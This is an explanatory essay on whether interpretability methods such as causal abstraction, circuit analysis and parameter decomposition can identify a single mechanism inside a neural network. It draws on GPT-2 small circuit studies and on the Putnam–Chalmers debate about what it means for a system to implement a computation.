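# Whether interpretability findings identify the one mechanism by which a neural network implements a concept

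## What it means to say that part of a network implements a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic in which each stage multiplies and adds numbers according to weights set during training. Anyone who has the weights can rerun every step exactly, but a person can't use millions of multiplications as an explanation, so researchers look for shorter descriptions. They may say that one group of components adds numbers, or that a certain pattern of values stands for the concept of refusal. These are claims that part of the network *implements* an algorithm or a concept. Researchers disagree about whether such a claim can ever be the only correct one for a given network, or whether several incompatible claims would fit it equally well.

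Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in 2020, and they find four meanings in use. The broadest covers all research on interpreting AI. The narrowest requires a causal mechanism, which is a regular function from some variables of a system (the causes) to others (the effects). Uniqueness is mostly a problem for the narrow sense, since nobody expects a mere correlation to be the only one.

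### A network small enough to follow

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method using a network that adds three whole numbers, x, y and z. A simplified version has three input units, a middle layer of two units, and one output unit. In the middle layer, unit A adds x and y, and unit B copies z. The output unit adds A and B. On the input (1, 2, 3), A and B both take the value 3, and the output is 6. These values are *activations*, and the activations of a layer form a vector, which is (3, 3) for the middle layer.

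Unit A is a simple case of a *feature*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts when a concept is present and that, when changed, changes the behaviour that depends on the concept. It defines a concept as any reusable unit of information that one can recognise in other contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. The definition of a feature is geometric because single units are often a poor guide to concepts. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

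Suppose the middle layer instead held two other units, C with the value (x + y) + 3z and D with the value (x + y) − z, and the output unit took their average. The network would still output x + y + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), C is 12 and D is 0, so neither unit equals x + y, which is 3. But a quarter of C plus three quarters of D equals x + y on every input. The feature is now a direction in the space of activations, and someone who inspected the units one at a time would miss it.

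A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a task. If the task is to add three numbers of which the last is always 0, then x, y, unit A and the output unit are enough, and the circuit can leave out B. Researchers usually check a circuit by *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution and observing how the output changes. Setting A to zero on the input (1, 2, 3) lowers the output from 6 to 3, so the output depends on A.

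Zero is an arbitrary choice, though. We could instead set A to its average value, which is 6 over the two inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and the output would become 9. We could also use the value A takes on some other input, which researchers call resampling. In real networks, the choice can determine the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

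Ablation shows that A matters but not what A holds. An *interchange intervention* is more informative. It runs the network on one input but replaces A's value with the value A takes on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the first the base input and the second the source input. Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), where A takes the value 9. When that 9 replaces A's value on the base input and the computation continues, the output changes from 6 to 12. The algorithm "add x and y, then add z" gives the same answer under the same replacement, since 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

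This swap cannot distinguish that algorithm from one that adds y and z first. If A held y + z, the result would be 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the first algorithm would give 12 and the second 15, and the network gives 12. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match on every pair of inputs. This is feasible with digits but not with English sentences, so researchers sample pairs and report the share that match, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. When an algorithm and a network respond alike to all matching interventions, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

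### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) makes a well-known circuit claim about a language model. It studies GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, on the *indirect object task*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A simple algorithm for this is to find all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

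GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It keeps a separate vector of activations for each word, and its 144 attention heads, arranged in 12 layers, copy information from one word's vector to another's. Wang and colleagues picked out 26 of these heads, grouped them into seven classes, and matched the three main classes to the three steps of the algorithm. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and record the position of the first. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that record to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to, so they copy "Mary".

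To test the circuit, they ablated every head outside it. They used averages, since later components may rely on a head's typical output as a constant, and zero ablation had given them noisy results. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the information about who occurs twice disappeared while the grammar stayed. Their measure was the gap between the model's raw score for the right name and its score for the wrong one. The whole model had an average gap of 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of it, or 87% of the full performance. They also used the circuit to predict an error. If the algorithm removes repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause trouble, and it did: the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on ordinary sentences. (They concede that someone could have thought of this test without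 the circuit.)

This is good evidence that the heads do something like what the labels suggest, but weaker evidence that the 26 heads are the one mechanism. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the score gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal hurt the circuit and the whole model by different amounts, and found sets for which the two differed by 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect. Throughout, they left the model's other main components running. These components transform each word's vector separately, and knocking out all the ones after the first layer destroyed the ability.

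Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small produces the right name 79.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names with each other and found that the model ranked the right one higher 99.3% of the time. Even the behaviour that a circuit is meant to explain depends somewhat on how it is scored.

### Three things that might not be unique

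A claim like the one about GPT-2 small can fail to be unique in the location it identifies, the algorithm it describes, or the concepts it assigns to the parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish the "where" of an explanation from the "what". Dividing the "what" into algorithm and concepts is useful because researchers can agree on the steps of an algorithm and still disagree about what an activation stands for.

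Location is the easiest to picture. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, each able to produce the answer on its own. Two researchers could each find a different circuit, and both circuits would perform the task perfectly. In practice, Méloux and colleagues counted 85 perfect circuits in one very small network, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

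The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) show how different algorithms can compute the same function. They agree on every input, but following the first means doubling and then adding, while following the second means adding and then doubling. With x = 3, the first calculation goes from 3 to 6 to 8, and the second from 3 to 4 to 8. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as a hypothesis about how something solves the task, with inner variables between input and output. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that agreement on all outputs is the weakest sense in which two algorithms can be the same, and that infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one in that sense.

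The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) give the same output for every x, so telling them apart requires changing the intermediate value. If that value is set to 7, the formula that doubles first outputs 9 and the one that adds first outputs 14. An interchange intervention, which copies the intermediate value from one run into another, does not distinguish them, because the output depends only on that value. If the value from a run with x = 5 is copied into a run with x = 3, both formulas output 12.

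*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests whether GPT-2 small, when summing three numbers from 1 to 10, follows any of three algorithms that differ in which pair they add first. All three reached only intermediate interchange intervention accuracy from layer 5 to layer 11. The tests therefore did not identify one order of addition, and quite possibly the model does not follow any of them cleanly.

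It can be unclear which concept a component's output represents. The S-inhibition heads, for example, affect the name movers, but their output might represent the name "John" or the position where "John" first occurs in the sentence. Either label would fit the results from ordinary sentences, because the name and its position go together in each one. Wang and colleagues built altered sentences that separated the two and found that both had an effect, with position having the larger one.

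A common standard for such labels comes from three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 and that Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information for its task. It must also be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property, so that a researcher who patches in the wrong value can predict the resulting mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these criteria can only show that something represents a property *for a given task*, which limits generality. It also drops the misrepresentation requirement.

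Neither version guarantees a one-to-one match between activations and properties. An activation may meet the criteria for two properties that always occur together, and one property may have several representations. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

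### Many mechanisms for one algorithm, many algorithms for one mechanism

Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* when different underlying mechanisms carry out the same function or algorithm, as when an abacus and a pocket calculator both add. Similarly, two separately trained networks might use different sets of attention heads to remove repeated names. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what that interpretation is. Biologists use the term *degeneracy* for a similar phenomenon, in which structurally different elements perform the same function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applies this idea to circuits inside a single model.

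Multiple realisation is no threat to the explanation of any one device. The existence of calculators does not make it unclear how an abacus works. The trouble comes from the opposite direction, when one fixed mechanism, with every weight and activation known, fits several algorithms. Then the doubt is about this very network. (Degeneracy within a single network falls somewhere between: the algorithm may be settled while its location is not.)

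Such a case lacks *identifiability*, a term from statistics. A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always lead to different distributions of data, so that unlimited data would reveal the true values. The weights of two parcels are not identifiable if the parcels are only ever weighed together, because the total is the same for 1 kg and 2 kg as for 2 kg and 1 kg. Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable when exactly one candidate meets fixed standards of validity. Identifiability therefore depends on the tests, and a stricter test may leave one candidate where a looser one left hundreds. Each parcel has a definite weight even if the scale cannot show it, but whether a network similarly has one true algorithm is disputed, and a failure of identifiability does not settle the dispute.

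### When two explanations conflict

Having many explanations is harmless if they are compatible. "The network adds three numbers" and "the network adds x and y, then adds z" are both true of the small network above, and the longer description only fills in a step that the shorter one leaves out. "The network adds y and z, then adds x" is also compatible with the short description but contradicts the long one.

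Ayonrinde and Jaburi sort such cases by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes and why, the algorithm and representations it uses, and how it physically runs. An account of what GPT-2 small computes in the indirect object task and an account of how its attention heads compute it can therefore both be correct.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting when they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but either give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The clause about algorithms seems right, but the one about location is too strict. In the imagined model with two identical circuits, "this circuit produces the answer" and "that circuit produces the answer" are both true, and a complete account would mention both. They conflict only if each researcher adds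 that nothing else in the network produces the answer. Researchers usually do imply this, however, when they write of "the" circuit for a task.

Even for algorithms, it is not always obvious whether two descriptions conflict or only use different notation. Suppose a network has one middle unit, whose activation is x + 1, and an output unit that doubles it. The network seems to add first and then double, computing 2(x + 1). But someone could interpret the middle unit using a code that subtracts 1 from its activation and doubles the result. Under that code, the unit stands for 2x and the output is always 2 more, so the network doubles first and computes 2x + 2. If any code is allowed, these are two descriptions of one mechanism. If the activation has to stand for its own value, they conflict, and only 2(x + 1) is correct.

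## The case that each trained network has one mechanism to be found

Researchers can measure a trained network completely and exactly, while most scientists work from partial and noisy measurements. The weights no longer change, every activation follows from earlier ones by arithmetic, and a researcher can read any value, or overwrite it and rerun the rest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a strange science because its measurements are exact and its experiments repeat perfectly, yet its practitioners still do not understand what they are measuring.

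These facts suggest an argument for uniqueness. There are facts about what causes what inside a network, and about what would happen if an activation had a different value. A claim that part of the network implements an algorithm is a claim about those causes. So it is either true or false, and when two such claims conflict, at least one is false. Someone who accepts this argument will probably say that researchers have found rival circuits for the same task because their tests were weak.

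Nobody disputes the part about causes, but the step from causes to algorithms is doubtful. This is because an algorithm is a much shorter description than the network's full arithmetic, and someone has to say which short description is right.

### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right description of a network is found in the network itself. Their *Explanatory View Hypothesis* is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They contrast this with an older view of a trained network as an oracle, whose predictions people believe because of its track record. They reason that a network that does well on unseen data must have learned regularities in its training data and must store them as some kind of internal structure. They call the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of this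 structure the *ur-explanation*, after the German prefix for "original". It consists of computations over learned representations and always concerns a given range of inputs.

If there is an ur-explanation, researchers can be right or wrong about it. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations on the inputs in question. This is stricter than requiring the same outputs. For the adding network whose middle layer holds x + y and z, the explanation "add y and z, then add x" always gives the right total, but on the input (1, 2, 3) it puts a 5 in the middle layer, where the network has only 3s.

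Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that ur-explanations exist by borrowing the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam's version, the best known, is that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were far from the truth, so the best theories are probably roughly true and the things they describe, such as electrons, probably exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to the network, whose success on new data would be miraculous if its representations did not correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to a researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations meet the usual criteria for representing something, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were wrong. Their example of a successful explanation is a 2023 account of how a small network does clock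 arithmetic. They admit that some other explanations do less well layer by layer.

This seems a decent argument that a successful explanation has got something right, but not that it is the only correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in their conclusion that ur-explanations are unique, though none of their premises is about uniqueness. If two conflicting explanations both predicted the activations well, the same reasoning would support believing each of them.

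The most faithful explanation of a network, the one that best matches its activations, is a complete trace of its computation. Every network has such a trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the straightforward explanation, and they agree that it is usually a bad one because it is as long as the computation. A good explanation has to compress, and they grant that the best compression depends on which concepts the interpreter already has and what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can tolerate more error than someone who wants to guarantee that it is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at some scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

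Those who think each trained network has one mechanism could reply that there is one fundamental explanation and many useful summaries of it. That is consistent, but unless the fundamental explanation is simply all of the network's arithmetic, we still need to know which structures belong to it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* tries to answer that question by defining mechanisms precisely enough for a computer to search for them. Earlier methods mostly divide up activations. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long list. With a longer list, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and there is no criterion for the correct length. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), such methods do not yet give a canonical way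 to divide a model into reusable mechanisms.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for mechanisms by dividing up a network's weights, since training stores whatever the network learns there. They treat all the weights as one long vector and each mechanism as another vector of the same length, which may involve neurons in several layers. Suppose a network has one mechanism for the fact that the sky is blue. Changing the weights along that mechanism's vector should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and removing the vector should make no difference on other inputs.

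A vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues look for components with three properties. The components must add up to the original weights (*faithfulness*, in a different sense from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's). The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (*minimality*), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (*simplicity*). All three properties rest on the idea that the shortest description of something is the best. Braun and colleagues say a neuron-by-neuron description would also be perfectly accurate, but it would be needlessly long and many of its parts would be polysemantic.

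Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with candidate components P₁ to P_C and adjusts them to reduce three penalties. With θ for the original weights, the penalties are:

- the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C;
- the difference between the original output on an input and the output when the network runs only on the k components that seem to matter most for that input;
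- a measure of the *rank* of each active component's weight matrices, which is roughly the number of independent directions that they read from and write to.

The weights of a network that copies two numbers can be split into components in more than one way. On the input (5, 3), the network outputs (5, 3). One split has a component that copies the first number, giving (5, 0), and one that copies the second, giving (0, 3). Another has a component that puts the average in both places, giving (4, 4), and one that puts half the difference in the first place and its negative in the second, giving (1, −1). In both splits, the components add up to the original weights and each has rank one.

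Minimality can decide between them, but only with the help of the data. If one of the two numbers is always 0, the copying split wins, because it needs one component per input and the other split needs two. If the two numbers are always equal or opposite, the averaging split wins for the same reason. If they vary freely, both splits need both components and the criteria do not choose between them. (We could also leave the weights whole, which means one component instead of two, but a more complicated one.)

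So two networks with identical weights could have different mechanisms if they were trained on different data. Braun and colleagues can accept this because they define minimality by the training data. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument from fixed weights, which was meant to show that the weights alone determine the mechanism.

### What the method has recovered

Braun and colleagues tested their method on three small networks for which they knew what the mechanisms should be. In the first, the middle layer has fewer units than there are input features, so the network has to store the features in overlapping directions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. The method found one component for each feature. The second network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and the method found a component for each function. The third spreads this kind of computation over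 several layers, and the method again recovered the functions. In all three networks, the components matched the expected mechanisms with only a small error.

This is evidence that the criteria pick out something sensible, especially because the right components did not line up with single neurons or layers. But the "known" mechanisms are the ones the researchers expect from the task they designed, one per feature or function. The networks learned their weights by training, so the researchers did not write the mechanisms in.

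They also had to guard against components that could reproduce the right outputs by a different computation from the network's own, so in some experiments they trained the components to match the network's intermediate activations as well. They list robustness to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses in advance, as something to improve. If the mechanisms found depend on these settings, the definition does not yet pick out a single set of mechanisms.

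The next version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), reduces the computation needed by using rank-one components and learning which of them matter on each input. It also explicitly defines a set of components as the network's mechanisms if the set has the desired properties. This definition does not guarantee that only one set qualifies.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter requirement. It should be possible to remove the components that are unnecessary on a given input, wholly or partly and in any combination, without affecting the output. The method searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and trains the components to reduce that change.

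Suppose a network has one mechanism for dogs. A decomposition could contain two copies of it, labelled "poodle" and "terrier", and a third component that cancels the surplus so that the total is correct. On a picture of a poodle, removing both the terrier copy and the canceller would leave one dog mechanism, and the output would stay the same. But removing only the canceller would leave two, and the output would change. The stricter test exposes the false split because it checks different combinations of removals. This addresses one source of non-uniqueness, and Bushnaq and colleagues report less feature splitting than with the activation-based methods they compared.

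Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Many of the components had roles that people could describe, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. One interaction between two components detects the word "it" together with a verb such as "is". The researchers also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model changed as they expected, which would be hard to achieve if the parts had no causal role. The search did not remove all redundancy, since the role of another pair of components mostly overlaps with that of the detector for "it". The model is also very small, and the researchers ask what kind of description should be shortest.

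Unlike Braun and colleagues, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its interpretable building blocks. He says that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. When he retrained a well-known image model with a better architecture but the same size and data, nearly all neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. He warns that such figures depend on the chosen thresholds, and he presents the whole idea as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supports it with tests of how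 well short descriptions predict when neurons fire.

If Cammarata is right, the network comes already divided into parts, which would help anyone hoping to find a single mechanism. But Bushnaq and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, divide networks into components that are not neurons. Both divisions could be useful, and they conflict only if someone claims that one of them is the only correct one. Uniqueness requires that claim, and its most committed supporters have not yet agreed on what the parts are.

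Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining models by decomposing them. As Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now gives more weight to research likely to help AI safety within 18 months. The reasons are practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour and the growing ability of models to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Neither change is much evidence against uniqueness, since a network could have only one mechanism for a concept even if finding it isn't the most urgent task.

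### Networks compiled from a known program

Another way to get a known answer is to start with the program. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs use a small language whose operations correspond to things transformers can do.

One example program calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". It marks each symbol with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, then averages the marks up to the current position. For "x a x", the marks are 1, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. In the compiled network, a layer of neurons makes the marks, an attention head averages them, and the marks have their own place in the activation vector. If an interpretability method reports something else, the researcher can count it as a mistake. This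 is very useful for testing methods, because researchers otherwise have no known answer to check them against.

The answer key may be incomplete, though. When a step works on each symbol separately, Tracr turns it into something like a lookup table that lists the output for every possible input. Writing such a step as 2x + 2 or as 2(x + 1) therefore produces the same table and the same weights, so nobody could tell from the network which version the programmer wrote. If a method reported 2x + 2 and the source file contained 2(x + 1), the method would be wrong only about the network's history, since both programs describe its workings equally well.

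A defender can answer that neither doubling nor adding happens separately inside this network, so the two programs differ only in wording. That seems right, since when programs store different intermediate values, Tracr generally puts those values in separate places and the weights differ. But then the correct answer includes only the steps that the network stores, and to apply this rule we must already know what counts as storing a step. The compiler determines this for a compiled network, but a trained network has no compiler to determine it, and its variables may be much less neatly separated. Success on compiled networks therefore shows that a method can find a mechanism that someone put there, not that every trained network has one.

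### From fixed causes to one description

Once a researcher has specified an algorithm, a rule for matching its variables to activations, a set of inputs and a tolerance for error, the network's weights determine whether that description fits. But the argument from fixed weights doesn't establish that only one description will fit.

The number 12 is also fixed, yet it equals both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. If the factors must be prime, the only answer is 2 × 2 × 3, and mathematicians can prove it. Parameter decomposition is a search for something like the prime factors of a network. It sets requirements for a decomposition, but there is no comparable proof that only one decomposition meets them, and the copying network shows that any such proof would need assumptions about the data.

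Untrained networks are a further difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. A random network has fixed weights and readable activations, just as a trained one does. If these were enough to guarantee one underlying algorithm, random networks would have one too, which few people would want to say.

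Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem because their argument relies on generalisation, which random networks lack. Theirs is therefore the stronger version of the case, but it depends on learned structure that researchers have to infer, rather than on weights that anyone can inspect. Bushnaq and colleagues describe components with the right properties as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but acknowledge in a footnote that one would first have to accept the philosophical claim that networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

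## The view that dispositions settle what a system computes

Philosophers of mind faced a more extreme version of this problem when they asked what makes it true that a brain carries out a particular computation. The simplest answer was that the brain's physical states match the states of the computation in the right order. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this standard is far too easy to meet, because every ordinary object meets it for every computation of a certain simple kind. If he was right and nobody has a better standard, saying that a network implements an algorithm means very little, since a rock might implement it too.

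The best-known reply is that computing depends on an object's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do on inputs or in states that do not occur.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam's argument concerns the *finite automaton*, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule about which state follows which. A traffic light is a simple example: red leads to green, green to amber, and amber back to red. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail before criticising it. For a rock and a traffic light, it goes like this:

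1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings affect it a little differently at each moment.
2. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:06. Let s₁ be the set of all the total states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₆. Since no total state recurs, the sets do not overlap.
3. Define "red" as being in s₁ or s₄, "green" as being in s₂ or s₅, and "amber" as being in s₃ or s₆.
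4. Over the six minutes, the rock is red, green, amber, red, green and amber, just as the rule for the traffic light requires.

The same method works for other objects and other machines. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. We can find it in the rock by regrouping the sets, so that A is s₁, s₃ or s₅ and B is s₂, s₄ or s₆. The same six minutes of the rock then fit both the traffic light and Putnam's automaton, and they would fit any other machine of this kind equally well.

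Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₄" is not a real state of the rock, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule it out. He also rejects the objection that the states change with time. Putnam uses the clock to pick out the sets, but each set contains physical conditions, and the rock would count as red in any of those conditions at any hour.

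Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reaches a similar conclusion with less detail. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. His main point is that computation, unlike mass, is not a physical feature of an object and exists only relative to an observer who interprets the object as computing. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. But we define a computer by the 0s and 1s that we assign to its states, and in principle we can assign them to anything, including trained pigeons.

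Searle concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. He thinks this would not help, because someone would still have to assign the 0s and 1s. The view still has defenders, including Schweizer, who accepts that a mere mapping is enough for implementation and therefore treats implementation as something observers ascribe to objects.

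### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock fails the test for a different reason. When we say that a traffic light goes from red to green, we mean that if the light were red, it would turn green, however it came to be red, and not just that green followed red this morning. Chalmers calls this a strong conditional, and the rock does not satisfy the strong conditionals of a traffic light.

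For one thing, the transitions that did occur are not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have been in slightly different total states from then on, and Putnam's sets may not include those states. Putnam argues that the rock's state in one minute does determine its state in the next, because a being who knew everything could deduce the later state from the earlier one, given the conditions around the rock throughout. Chalmers replies that this deduction uses information about the second minute to predict the rock's state in that minute.

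The other failure is that the mapping leaves out states that never occur. Suppose the traffic light also has a flashing state that leads to red and occurs only when someone switches it on. No one does so between 12:00 and 12:06, so no state of the rock corresponds to flashing, and nothing makes it true that a flashing state of the rock would have led to a red one. Putnam has matched the rock to a *trace*, the record of a single run, and many different machines can leave the same trace.

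Putnam had anticipated roughly this objection, and replied that claims about what would have happened depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, and that similarity is too vague to be useful here. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't involve similarity because they cover all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in a given state, just as the law of gravity covers all pairs of masses.

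In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) responds to Chalmers by defending a weaker result, that over a finite period every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton as it runs a program. Chalmers could accept that, so they disagree about whether a trace is enough. It may be for some purposes, but not for interpretability, because someone who studies a circuit wants to know what the network will do with sentences it hasn't been tested on, and a trace contains no information about those.

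The problem of the cloud hardly arises for neural networks, because their arithmetic gives the same result every time. The problem of states that do not occur is serious, and is a good reason to overwrite activations instead of only recording them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat Chalmers's machines as causal models, so that a claim about what a system would do in some state becomes a claim about the result of putting it in that state. We can do this to a network, though we can only imagine doing it to a rock. But they note that an interchange intervention only uses values that arise on some real input. Passing such tests is therefore weaker than satisfying all of Chalmers's conditionals.

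### How far the conditionals go

Having refuted Putnam's argument, Chalmers goes on to repair it. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. Suppose it also contains a dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone leaves it in. With the dial at 1, let the clock's successive states stand for red, green, amber, red and so on. With the dial at 2, let them stand for flashing, red, green, amber and so on. The flashing state now has a physical counterpart. If someone had set the dial to 2 and started the clock, the rock would have been flashing and would then have turned red. All the strong conditionals hold, and the method works for any automaton without inputs. (The clock must never run out of states, but Chalmers thinks this is realistic enough.)

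Chalmers takes this to show that automata without inputs are too simple to be interesting, because they can only follow a fixed sequence of states that eventually repeats. When an automaton has inputs, its next state depends on both its present state and the input, and a clock unaffected by its surroundings cannot reproduce that dependence.

But we can repair this too by giving the system an *input memory*, a part that ends up in a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then use the memory to work out which state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and label the system's state accordingly. Any system with a dial, an input memory and the right outputs will implement every automaton that has those outputs. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that checks whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and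 an input memory to the first machine, it also counts as implementing the second. He finds this very counterintuitive, but accepts that it follows if an automaton's states have no internal structure.

This result is much closer to neural networks than the rock is. If a layer's activations are different for every input, the layer is already an input memory. Consider again the network that adds 1 and then doubles, and the code under which its middle unit stands for 2x. Whenever the unit is in the state that the code labels 6, the output is 8, and this would still be true if a researcher put it in that state by hand. So the relabelled account satisfies the strong conditionals, even though the unit seems to add before anything doubles. (Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general theorem along these lines, for alignment maps with no restrictions.)

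### Machines with separate parts

Chalmers solves this by requiring the states to have parts. In what he calls a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of components, like the squares of a tape or the activations in a layer. The rule gives the next value of each component, which may depend on the values of all the others and on the input. To implement such a machine, a physical system must have a separate region for each component. The strong conditionals must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that no actual run produces.

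Suppose someone tries to fake a three-component machine by giving each of three regions its own input memory, which records that region's starting value and the inputs since then. If the first region's state from one run is combined with the second and third regions' states from another, the labels will give the wrong answer for most combinations. This is because the first component's next value should normally depend on all three components, but in the fake it depends only on the first region, which has no record of the others. An interchange intervention combines parts of different runs of a network in the same way.

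Someone could build a fake by making every region record the history of all three. That would work, but each region would triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps. The growth is even faster for a machine with more components, and a fake of something as complex as a brain would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second. So no fake of this kind will ever exist, although it still bothers Chalmers that one is logically possible. He suggests that a further rule could exclude it, perhaps by requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he doesn't work out the details.

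I think this answer to Putnam succeeds. It also shows why a network with many interacting units is harder to misdescribe than a rock. But it leaves open three questions that matter a great deal for interpretability.

Chalmers's rule that each value must have its own region may exclude too much. Chalmers himself gives the example of virtual memory, where a computer moves a value to wherever there is free space, so the value has no fixed region. The rule has a similar problem with networks. In the adding network with middle units C and D, x + y is a quarter of C plus three quarters of D, and z is a quarter of the difference between them. Both quantities use both units, so neither has a region of its own. Taken literally, the rule says that this network does not add x and y and then add z. Yet the two quantities are independent in the sense that one can change without the other. If we add 1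 to both C and D, for example, x + y goes up by 1 and z stays the same.

A natural condition would allow components to overlap as long as we can change each one without changing the others. Chalmers is open to a weaker condition of this kind, and he shows why some condition is needed. If each component can be any grouping of the system's total states, then the division into components imposes no constraint, and we are again describing a machine without internal structure.

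The rule about parts also does not help with very simple algorithms. Both 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) have only one intermediate value between input and output, so there is nothing to recombine, and the middle unit can be relabelled as before. One could insist that an activation must stand for its own value, but that is a restriction on labels that does not follow from dispositions.

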